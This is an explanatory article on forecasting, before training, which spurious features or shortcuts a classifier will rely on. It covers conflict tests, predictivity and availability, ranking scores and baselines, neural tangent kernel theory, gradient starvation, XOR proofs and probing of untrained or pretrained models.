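# Forecasting which spurious features a model will learn before it is trained on them

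## What does it mean to forecast a spurious feature, and how is a forecast scored?

A machine-learning classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort inputs into categories. The examples often fit more than one rule. Suppose a developer wants to separate computer code from ordinary prose, and in the training set all the code has Spanish comments and variable names while all the prose is in English. Checking for code sorts this set perfectly, and so does checking for Spanish. Training may produce either rule or a blend of the two, and the difference appears only when a user submits code with English comments and variable names, or prose in Spanish.

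Forecasting a spurious feature means predicting, before training, which of the available rules a model will learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) describes an old example from image recognition, in which classifiers rely mainly on an object's texture, while people rely on its shape. Such a classifier does well on most photographs but may mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because of the cat's wrinkled skin.

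### The grid and the conflict test

Crossing the two properties in the example gives four kinds of text.

| | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | used for training, label "code" | held back for the conflict test |
| **Prose** | held back for the conflict test | used for training, label "prose" |

The two rules always agree on the training cells, which lie on the diagonal, and disagree on the other two. For Spanish prose, the language rule gives the label "code" and the code rule gives "prose"; for English code, the labels are reversed. A conflict test runs the trained classifier on these held-back cells to show which rule it learned.

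The test needs both cells, Spanish prose and English code. If training went wrong and a classifier answered "code" to everything, it would look like a pure language detector on Spanish prose alone and a perfect code detector on English code alone. Averaged over both cells, it follows each feature half the time, which correctly shows that it favors neither.

In this example, code is the target feature, the property the designer wants the model to use. Language is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but may not predict it elsewhere. These roles depend on the designer's goal, so a developer who wanted a language detector could train on the same texts with the roles swapped. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter definition in its experiments, where a target feature determines the label in every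 possible example and every other feature is spurious. Hermann and colleagues note that the literature treats "spurious feature" and "shortcut" as near synonyms. Separating the terms is useful for forecasting, so here "shortcut" means a spurious feature that a trained model has been shown to rely on. Before training there are only candidate features, and a forecast can rank only the candidates that somebody has listed.

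Real datasets are rarely a clean grid, but they usually contain some examples where a cue conflicts with the correct label. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, measures how often a classifier gives these examples the label that the cue suggests, and compares this with the rate in a control group without the cue. The control group is needed because classifiers make mistakes for many reasons. If a code detector labels 12% of Spanish prose as code but also 11% of English prose, the language is probably not causing the errors.

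### Predictivity, availability and reliance

Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the training label. Hermann and colleagues define it for two classes, numbered −1 and +1, as Pr(y = sign(z)), the probability that the sign of the feature z matches the label y. In the example, language and code both have a predictivity of 1.

Availability is how easily a model can extract a feature from its input, regardless of how predictive the feature is. Hermann and colleagues introduced the term because predictivity alone does not explain which features networks use. In their experiments, a network could rely on a sufficiently available feature over a more predictive one.

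Reliance is how far the trained model's answers follow a feature in a conflict test. In the simplest case it is a percentage. If the classifier gives the answer that language suggests on 170 of 200 conflicting texts, its reliance on language is 85%. Hermann and colleagues use a finer measure. They put 900 test points, spread evenly over the possible combinations of two features, through the model and compute how closely its decisions track the spurious feature minus how closely they track the target. The result runs from −1 to +1. They then subtract the same quantity for the statistically optimal classifier:

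shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

The subtraction is there because, with imperfect and correlated features, even the best possible classifier may make some use of the spurious one.

What reliance costs after deployment can be written out exactly. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a study of programs that choose an algorithm for a given problem, takes a predictor h and a second predictor h̄, which is h with its output averaged over the spurious feature. For squared error,

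E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²]

The last term is the variation in the output that comes from the spurious feature. It cannot be negative, so removing the reliance can only lower the error. The identity holds as long as the spurious feature carries no information about the label in deployment beyond what the target gives. If the feature still adds some information, some reliance on it may be justified.

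When two features predict the label equally well, we cannot use predictivity to forecast which one a model will learn. Any statistic based on how often each feature occurs with each label has the same value for language and code. The training loss, the error score that training reduces, is also the same for both, because the two rules make the same predictions on every training text. They also make the same predictions on new texts from the same source, so an ordinary test set will not show which one the model uses.

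Even then, networks rely on some features more than others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained image classifiers on diagonal sets, in which cues such as colour, shape and scale predicted the label equally well, and found that the networks tended to favour the cues in a particular order. That order must therefore depend on how the features appear in the input and on the model that processes it.

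Whether a model learns a spurious feature depends partly on the model itself. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a set of handwritten digits with a white patch in the bottom left corner of every even digit and the bottom right corner of every odd one. A plain fully connected network, which is sensitive to position, learned to rely on the patch and failed on test images where the patch was placed at random. The same patch did not harm a network that processes pieces of the image separately before combining them. A list of "easy features" drawn up without considering the model is therefore an incomplete forecast.

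Availability is harder to measure separately from predictivity than to define separately. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a spurious feature rose with its correlation with the true label. An indicator computed on the training set may therefore be measuring predictivity instead of availability, so a careful comparison holds predictivity fixed, as the grid does.

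### What a forecaster may look at

Forecasts can draw on different kinds of evidence, some of which take more work to gather. Using the data alone takes the least work: the forecaster counts how often each candidate feature occurs with each label, or reads a sample of the examples. Examining the starting model takes more. This is the model with random weights before any training, or with pretrained weights before fine-tuning (further training on a narrower dataset). The forecaster can feed it texts and train a probe, a small classifier meant to detect a feature from the model's internal activations. A pilot run takes more work still, because the forecaster has to train a model, usually a smaller one, and give it the conflict test. Finally, the forecaster can start the real run and watch its first steps.

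A prediction made by watching the real run is a forecast only in a weaker sense. By then the developer has chosen the data and begun paying for the training, so they can use the forecast to stop a bad run but not to avoid starting it. There is also no natural cutoff between watching 1% of the steps, which still leaves something to predict, and watching 99%, which is mostly reporting the result. The forecaster should therefore state how much of the run they used.

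Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, put this trade-off into mathematics. They forecast the final performance score of a fine-tuning run, and they divide the forecaster's information into a static part, available before training, and a dynamic part, which grows with the amount of computation c spent on the run. For the best possible forecaster the expected squared error is

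L(c) = L_int + V_opt(c)

L_int is the uncertainty that would remain even after seeing the whole course of training, so no forecaster can get below it. V_opt(c) is the extra uncertainty from having seen only the beginning. It falls as c grows, but under Luo and colleagues' assumptions about the later, settled phase of training, it falls no faster than a power law, K·c^(−α). They do not apply this to the choice between features, but the same reasoning carries over. A forecast made before the first step is subject to all of V_opt, so it would be unfair to compare its accuracy directly with that of a forecast made a tenth of the way through.

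*TuneAhead* (2026), which also predicts fine-tuning performance, shows how to report such results. It tests the full method, a version that uses only descriptions of the dataset, such as text length and lexical diversity, and a version that uses only signals from a short trial run, such as how fast the loss falls. Readers can then see how much each kind of evidence contributed.

### How to score a ranking

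Suppose a forecaster ranks five candidate features by how much the model will rely on them, from most to least. After training, conflict tests give the observed ranking.

| Candidate feature | Forecast rank | Observed rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation summarizes the comparison as a number between −1 (exactly reversed) and +1 (exactly right). For n features without ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. Here S is 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

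A simpler measure is the share of pairwise winners, which is the fraction of feature pairs that the forecast puts in the right order. Five features make ten pairs. The forecast reverses two of them, A and B and D and E, and orders the other eight correctly, so it scores 0.8.

The two scores can differ substantially. If the feature forecast to rank first had come last and the other four had each moved up a place, the squared rank differences would add up to 20 and the Spearman correlation would be exactly 0, although 6 of the 10 pairs would still be right. One large misplacement lowers the Spearman correlation more than it lowers the pair score. Neither score accounts for margins, so misordering two features that the model treats almost alike can lower it as much as misordering two when the model strongly prefers one.

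With only five features, a high correlation can also arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so a random ordering would do at least this well about 7% of the time.

A third score measures how much counter-evidence the model needs before it switches from the spurious feature to the target feature. In the running example, counter-evidence is Spanish prose with the label "prose", which shows the model that a text in Spanish is not necessarily code. Lovering and colleagues built datasets of English sentences, each starting from 2,000 examples, and added counter-evidence at rates of 0, 0.1, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%. Their score is the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model performs almost perfectly, with an F-score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.99. A low rate means that the model was already close to using the target feature. To test an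 indicator, they computed its Spearman correlation with this score across many pairs of features. The score distinguishes cases that a plain conflict test would group together as "followed the spurious feature", but it is coarse because they tested only seven rates.

Some forecasts are probabilities rather than rankings. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ask, before training, for the probability that fine-tuning a given language model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given kind of misbehaviour. They use the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the misbehaviour significantly increased and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. They also use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case where the increase occurred received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case where it did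 not. Plain accuracy would be misleading because only about 22% of their test cases are positive, so a forecaster who always says "no" is right about 78% of the time.

### Baselines

A score means little without a baseline. A coin toss gets half the pairs right on average and has an average rank correlation of zero. Ranking by predictivity alone is a stronger baseline when the candidate features differ in predictivity, and it requires only counting. On the grid, it produces a tie. An indicator that requires access to the model's activations should do better than both baselines.

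The most demanding baseline uses the result of training the same model on the same data with another random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training) as the forecast. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed how much the seed can matter in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another, varying only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test examples. But their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where shared words wrongly suggest that the first sentence implies the second.

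A forecast made from the data and the pretrained weights could at best have predicted the average and the spread, not how each copy would perform. The variation was also uneven, with the copies behaving fairly consistently on five of the six main categories of examples in the conflict test. Seed noise therefore has to be measured separately for each feature.

Rerunning the training with a new seed takes a lot of compute, and a good forecast can be more accurate. If reliance varies from seed to seed with variance σ², using one run to predict another gives an expected squared error of 2σ², because both runs contain noise. A forecaster who knew the average over all seeds would have an expected squared error of σ². Many studies don't compare their forecasts with a rerun. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how training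 one trait into a language model shifts its other traits. They compared several predictors, including the results of the same training on other models, but ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so it is hard to tell how much of their predictors' error was avoidable.

### Forecasts and correlations found afterwards

A forecast in the full sense is written down before anyone knows the result. Much of the evidence about indicators is weaker, because researchers train the models, measure the indicator, and then report that it correlates with what the models learned. Such a correlation is useful, but the researchers can choose among many layers to probe, several ways to turn a measurement into a score, and usually more than one model to report. If a researcher tried ten independent indicators with no predictive value on five features, at least one would reach a correlation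 of 0.8 about half the time.

Lovering and colleagues measured their indicator and the models' behaviour on the same 20 datasets. They had a stated hypothesis about which version of the indicator should work, which limits their freedom to choose among versions, and they caution that they have not shown the relationship to be causal. Chen and colleagues held out datasets as well as the five most capable of their 17 models, so their method is scored on results that were not used to fit it. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to predict the trait shifts from a description of the experiment and the definitions of the tests, without access to the results. This is the closest of the three to the forecast a developer needs, because a developer deciding whether to train on a dataset has no results either.

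## Why does a network prefer one predictive feature to another?

Both rules fit every training example on the grid of code and prose, so any preference must come from how training changes the network. Hermann and colleagues studied this using artificial data in which they could set each feature's predictivity and availability separately.

### Artificial data with two adjustable features

Each example starts as a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the spurious feature and z_c for the target feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ. A larger μ separates the classes further, and the sign of z matches the label with probability

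ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2))

The feature's predictivity is 0.9 when μ is 1.28 and 0.85 when μ is 1.04. In the main experiments, z_s and z_c also have a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

The network does not receive these two numbers directly. Hermann and colleagues multiply each one by a random direction w in a 100-dimensional space and by a factor α, then add the results to get the input:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

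The factor α is the feature's amplification, which represents both a large numerical range and redundant appearance in many parts of the input. Nesting, which is also varied, is the number of random nonlinear layers that a feature passes through before the addition. A deeply nested feature is still in the input, but the network has to undo more layers to recover it. Amplification and nesting change a feature's availability but not its predictivity.

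Their measure of reliance uses the network's decisions ŷ on the n = 900 test points:

reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| )

The score runs from −1 to +1 when ŷ is coded as 0 or 1. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's, which is linear in this case. With predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9 and a correlation of 0.6, the optimal classifier gives the spurious feature about 40% as much weight as the target feature, so a network that does the same has no shortcut bias.

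The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of 128 units with ReLU activations, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the one that was amplified more. When the spurious feature was amplified enough, the network relied more on it even if it was less predictive than the other feature.

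Hermann and colleagues then varied the network's depth and activation function. Deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias when predictivity was 0.85 for the spurious feature and 0.9 for the target, with an amplification ratio of 64. With both predictivities at 0.9 and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh activations had a larger bias than a network without nonlinear activations. Nesting had a similar effect to amplification. When both features were equally amplified, networks favoured a shallow spurious feature over a deeply nested target.

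They repeated the test with images and ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier. Each image contained a circle whose colour carried the spurious feature and a square whose colour carried the target. When the two colours were equally predictive, enlarging the circle from 400 pixels to up to five times that size increased the shortcut bias. With the circle at four times its original size, the network was biased toward the circle's colour even when it was less predictive than the square's. A forecaster can measure an object's size before training, but nobody knows the amplification or nesting of a feature in an ordinary photograph.

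### The neural tangent kernel

Theory offers a more general way to measure availability. When training adjusts the weights to improve the output on one example, the outputs on other examples change too. For a small step, the effect of example x′ on example x is proportional to

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output on x would change with each weight, and the brackets denote a dot product. K is the neural tangent kernel. If it is large for pairs of Spanish texts, a training step that labels one Spanish text "code" will push other Spanish texts toward "code" as well.

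The values of K for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of outputs across the training set, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns that pattern. In an infinitely wide network, K stays constant during training. For squared error and a learning rate η, the share of the initial error that remains along a pattern after time t is then

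e^(−ηλt)

If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has an eigenvalue of 1, about 63% of the error remains along the second when only 1% remains along the first. A network therefore learns features fastest when they line up with patterns that have large eigenvalues. This equation describes how fast the network learns each feature, but not whether it keeps relying on the one it learned first.

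Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to explain why nonlinear networks showed an amplification bias and linear ones showed little. A linear network, which has no activation functions, can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs. If a feature becomes 64 times larger, its weight in the best weighted sum becomes 64 times smaller, and the predictions stay the same.

Their proof takes a different route. It assumes a very wide network with two layers and classes whose examples lie close to their averages. Under these assumptions the kernel of a linear network has a single nonzero eigenvalue, so the learned function is one fixed pattern times a coefficient. Their sensitivity measure tracks how rescaling a feature changes the mix of patterns, and with one pattern there is no mix to change. The ReLU kernel, which they approximate with a quadratic function, has two patterns. Rescaling a feature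 changes their proportions, and the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product

amplification × μ

This product expresses the trade-off between availability and predictivity. If the spurious feature has a predictivity of 0.85 and the target 0.9, the spurious feature has the larger product once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the target's.

That threshold isn't usable for a real network. The features first differ in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, so the theorem establishes the direction of the bias but little about its size. The experiments also used deeper networks and classes that overlapped considerably, so they support the predicted direction but do not test the threshold.

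### When linear networks have a preference too

A linear network can still favour a spurious feature for reasons other than amplification. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses a linear network trained on clusters of examples. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the large clusters and conflicts with it in the small ones. Larger clusters produce larger eigenvalues, so the network learns their directions faster.

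The paper also derives how much each direction counts once training has minimized the squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on the direction of cluster k has size

π_k m_k / (s + π_k m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and s is the average variance within clusters. The table gives an example with two clusters of 45% and two of 5%, all with m = 1.

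| Cluster's share of the data | Weight if s = 0 | Weight if s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.20 |

The size of the clusters affects the final weights only if the clusters have some spread, in which case the large ones get more than three times the weight of the small ones. Hermann and colleagues' theorem assumes very little spread, which removes this effect. The clusters are more spread out in standard test sets such as Waterbirds, where the background of a photograph predicts the type of bird.

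The same formula shows a weakness of using eigenvalues to forecast reliance. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises its eigenvalue, but beyond a certain distance it lowers the final weight. The feature a network learns fastest may therefore not end up with the most weight.

Another explanation for shortcuts is the loss function. Some researchers have argued that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, pushes a network toward spurious features because it keeps rewarding the network for classifying examples more confidently. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* tested this by adding a penalty on large outputs. As the penalty grows, a linear network approaches the squared-error solution, which still favours the larger clusters. Shortcuts can therefore arise without cross-entropy, though it may contribute to them.

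### Gradient starvation and simplicity bias

Two earlier accounts describe how one feature can hold back another. In *Gradient Starvation* (2021), Pezeshki and colleagues studied how a network trained with cross-entropy can learn some predictive features and miss others. For a two-class problem, each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^γ)

where γ is the margin, which is positive and large when the network is confidently correct. At a margin of 0 the value is 0.5, and at a margin of 5 it is less than 0.007. Once an easy feature classifies most examples confidently, they contribute almost nothing to learning a second feature. Pezeshki and colleagues defined a feature's "strength" to identify which features would dominate, but as Hermann and colleagues point out, this strength combines predictivity with availability.

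Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to use the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) studies its extreme form, in which a network relies on the simple feature almost exclusively. For example, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022), Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues trained a network on 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The network relied mainly on the digits.

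### A proof for one simple and one complex feature

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a version of this happens in a network whose features change during training. The kernel theory above cannot describe such changes because it holds K constant.

In this problem, each input is a list of d numbers, all −1 or +1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match. This rule, called exclusive or (XOR), is the target feature. The third number is the spurious feature, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are random. Neither of the first two numbers predicts the label alone, so the network needs their product to compute the target feature, but it can read the spurious feature from a single number.

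The network has two layers with ReLU activations, and training uses new examples at every step. At first its outputs are close to zero and all examples contribute about equally to the gradient. The spurious feature gets a consistent push from the start. The target feature grows by a similar factor per step, but its initial push is about √d times smaller, or 100 times smaller when d is 10,000. The spurious feature soon dominates the network's answers.

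Gradient starvation then keeps the target feature from growing much, because examples where the spurious feature agrees with the label have large margins and contribute little to further learning. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the features agree and 0% on examples where they conflict, even with enough data to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The proof requires the conflicting examples to become very rare as d grows, with λ much smaller than 1/log d. If they remain a fixed fraction of the data, the outcome may differ. In simulations with d = 100, the target stayed suppressed in a run with 10% conflicting examples, but with a large enough fraction, some units began to learn it around step 500. The network also kept the spurious feature in separate units.

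LaBonte and Muthukumar also analyse a simplified model with one unit. After the spurious feature has levelled off, the target grows at a rate of

2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ)

This is about 0.40 when 10% of examples conflict and 0.09 when 1% do. Reducing the conflicting examples tenfold therefore slows the target's growth more than fourfold. For a fixed fraction, these results come from simulations and an idealized model and have not been proven for the whole network.

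### Batch size and the game-theoretic account

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) argues that which feature a network prefers also depends on how many examples it processes at each step. The paper models training as a game in which each example is a player with two strategies. One mainly trains a part of the network that handles the target feature, and the other mainly trains a part that handles the spurious feature. An example's payoff is the reduction in its loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, though examples occasionally switch strategies at random.

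Li and colleagues prove that all examples end up with the spurious strategy if every step uses the full training set. With small random batches, they all end up with the target strategy, provided that the training set is large enough and the target strategy has the higher basic payoff. This is because a single example makes up a larger share of a small batch, so a few examples that favour the target can steer some updates.

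Li and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the two parts of the network already exist and do not overlap, and that each example has only two strategies of equal strength. They tested the account on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour agrees with the class 90% of the time. A network trained on the full set at each step reached 97.10% accuracy on ordinary test data, compared with 98.06% with batches of 128. This is weak evidence about shortcuts because ordinary test data has the same correlation between colour and class. They also measured shortcut bias directly, which is more relevant, and found that smaller batches reduced it while adding random noise to the images increased it.

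This result does not necessarily contradict the XOR theorem, in which small-batch training learns the spurious feature. The theorem assumes that conflicting examples are extremely rare and that batches are much larger than the number of input dimensions, so the updates contain little random variation. Because neither result covers all small-batch training, a forecast should specify the batch size and the amount of conflicting data as well as the features.

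### Can "simple" be defined in advance?

Saying that networks prefer simple features is circular if "simple" means whatever networks learn. Some measures of feature importance are circular in the same way when used as forecasts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues, for instance, average how strongly a trained network's output responds to changes in each part of the input. Using this measure, they found that a network trained to detect lipstick in photographs of faces relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in the test images reduced accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22. This method is useful for finding a shortcut, but only after the network has been trained.

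The XOR problem provides a definition of simplicity that doesn't depend on which feature the network ends up preferring. A feature the network can compute from a weighted sum of the inputs is simpler than one that needs a product of inputs. But in Hermann and colleagues' amplification experiments, the networks still preferred one feature to the other even though a weighted sum could recover either.

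Li and colleagues predict which feature a network will prefer from the share of the input's variance that each feature explains. In Colored-MNIST, colour explains 25.43% and the digit class explains 16.61%, so the measure correctly predicts a preference for colour. But the digit figure is misleading because colour and class agree 90% of the time. As a result, the average colours of the two digit classes differ by 0.8 times the difference between the two colours. This alone would give the digit class about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%, so nearly all of its share may come from colour. To avoid this, a forecaster could compute the shares on a balanced set where colour and class are independent.

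Even a perfect measure of the data would not be enough, because the model matters too, as it did with the patched digits. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* trained two copies of ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs, using photographs in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light. The copy that started from random weights relied more on a shortcut that combined colour with the type of animal. The copy pretrained on ImageNet, a photograph collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the correct label. A workable definition of simplicity therefore has to take the starting model into account, though it need not consider the trained one.

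### What a forecaster can compute

The neural tangent kernel meets this requirement. A forecaster can take a few hundred examples, compute the gradient of the starting model's output on each, and fill in the matrix K. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* did this with 500 examples and scored how well a feature lines up with the large eigenvalues:

availability = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² ‖K‖)

g lists the feature's value (−1 or +1) for each example, and ‖K‖ is the overall size of the matrix. In the cat and dog experiment, the score reversed when the model's behaviour did. It also rose when the researchers enlarged an artificial patch that predicted the label of handwritten digits. But in the main tests on photographs, they chose the shortcut labels after looking at the trained model's predictions, so those tests are not forecasts.

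The score also can't distinguish language from code in the grid of code and prose, because the two features have the same value on every training text and therefore the same g. To separate them, the forecaster has to include Spanish prose and English code when computing K. The starting model can process these texts without training on them.

The kernel can also predict the result of the conflict test itself. For an infinitely wide network trained to completion with squared error, starting from outputs of zero, the output on a new text x is

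f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ Y

where X is the set of training texts and Y their labels. A forecaster could apply this to the conflicting texts and see which feature the answers follow. Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain the direction of a bias, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* uses it to compare features; neither scores this kind of prediction against a conflict test on a trained network.

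The formula is only approximate for a real network because K changes as the network learns. The starting kernel also leaves out the batch-size effect that Li and colleagues describe.

The availability score can fail even when the forecaster has listed the right feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. The background had a lower availability score than the correct label, yet the trained network's answers followed the background more closely. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, since most of them were. The correct label agreed with "land bird" more often than the background did, so it got the higher score.

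## Can a probe on the untrained or pretrained model show which feature will be used?

A tangent kernel requires a gradient for every example. A probe requires only activations, the numbers that a network's layers produce as they process an input. To train a probe, the forecaster freezes the network, runs some texts through it and records the activations h at one layer. For a feature with two values, such as Spanish and English, the probe is a logistic regression:

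Pr(Spanish | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts only the weights w and the constant b until the estimates match the known languages as closely as possible. For a feature with more than two values, the formula becomes softmax(Ah + b), where the matrix A has one row per value. The feature's decodability is the probe's accuracy on new texts.

The forecaster trains one probe for each candidate feature, ranks the features by decodability, and predicts that the network will rely most on the top-ranked one. This is plausible because a classifier's last layer also computes a weighted sum of activations, so a linear probe measures what that layer could read before training changes anything else. If training changed only the last layer, the tangent kernel would be the dot product of those activations, h(x)·h(x′), but training usually changes the earlier layers too. Ivanova, Hewitt and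 Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, call linear readout a reasonable proxy for what a network can use, but note that most steps between layers are nonlinear.

Like the kernel, the probes need texts from all four cells of the grid to tell language from code. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot-control models, distinguishes weak decodability, where a probe works on inputs like its training data, from strong decodability, where it still works after the researchers alter the input. A language probe trained only on the diagonal could score perfectly on texts like its training data and still fail on Spanish prose.

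### The test on untrained networks

Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested this idea in *What shapes feature representations?* using 100,000 artificial images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained linear probes on the upper layers of two image classifiers with random weights, AlexNet and ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest feature to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

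They then trained networks on images where two of the features predicted the label perfectly and the third was irrelevant. Afterwards they froze these networks and probed them in the same way, using images where the features were independent.

| Features that predicted the label | More decodable before training | More decodable after training |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Colour | Colour |
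| Shape and texture | Shape | Shape |

The order was the same in both architectures. In some layers, the feature the model used less became less decodable than it had been in the untrained network, although it predicted every label. Hermann and Lampinen concluded that analysing an untrained model can be a way to predict, with little compute, which features it might use.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. With only two contests, random guessing would get both right a quarter of the time. Also, the image experiments measured what the trained networks represented but included no conflict test to show which feature their answers followed.

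A second experiment did measure reliance, using lists of 32 zeros and ones as inputs. The first half contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum can compute, and the second half contained a hard feature based on XOR. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's predictivity ranged from 0.5 to 1. Hermann and Lampinen trained a five-layer network on 256 examples and tested its reliance on each feature using data where the other one no longer predicted the label. When the easy feature's predictivity was 0.8, the network relied more on it than on the hard feature, even though the hard feature was more predictive.

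Before training, a probe could decode the easy feature with about 75% accuracy, while the hard feature was near chance. This correctly forecast that the network would rely on the easy feature when that feature's predictivity was 0.8. But the forecast would have been the same at every level of predictivity, because decodability in an untrained network doesn't depend on the training labels. When the easy feature predicted the label poorly, the network relied on the hard one instead. A forecaster therefore has to weigh decodability against predictivity, and the experiment gives no general formula for doing so.

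### When the probe does the learning

A probe is itself a trained model, so its accuracy may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this using ELMo, an early language model. In their main task, probes predicted each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. In the control task, each distinct word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could only do well by memorizing words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the main task minus its accuracy on the control task.

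| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can memorize far more. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

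*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control task doesn't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. A control is more informative when it matches the particular shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, probes predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will recover a correct answer when the researchers patch them into the model. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

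In the code example, if the Spanish texts were longer than the English ones, a language probe might be detecting length rather than language. The forecaster could check this by comparing Spanish and English texts of equal length.

### Decodable but unused

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information that probes can read. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed the directions it used from the activations. For a single direction w, the removal is

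h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

They repeated this until no linear probe could do much better than always guessing the most common value. They then had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Its input included the words it was predicting, and before any removal it predicted about 94% of them correctly. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
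|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Across six linguistic properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between how accurately a probe could identify a property and how much removing it hurt BERT's word prediction (p = 0.871). For example, probes identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not make BERT worse at predicting words.

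The individual cases are more convincing than the correlation. Removing grammatical relations took out 738 directions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. If importance is measured as the damage beyond that random control, the rank correlation in the table rises to about 0.58. Both correlations are imprecise because they are based on only six properties.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but probes could still predict it from the trained models with 78% to 83% accuracy. Much of the information came from pretrained word representations, because accuracy fell to between 61% and 63% when the researchers started from random ones. In a separate artificial task,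 probes could detect a letter that the researchers had inserted at random.

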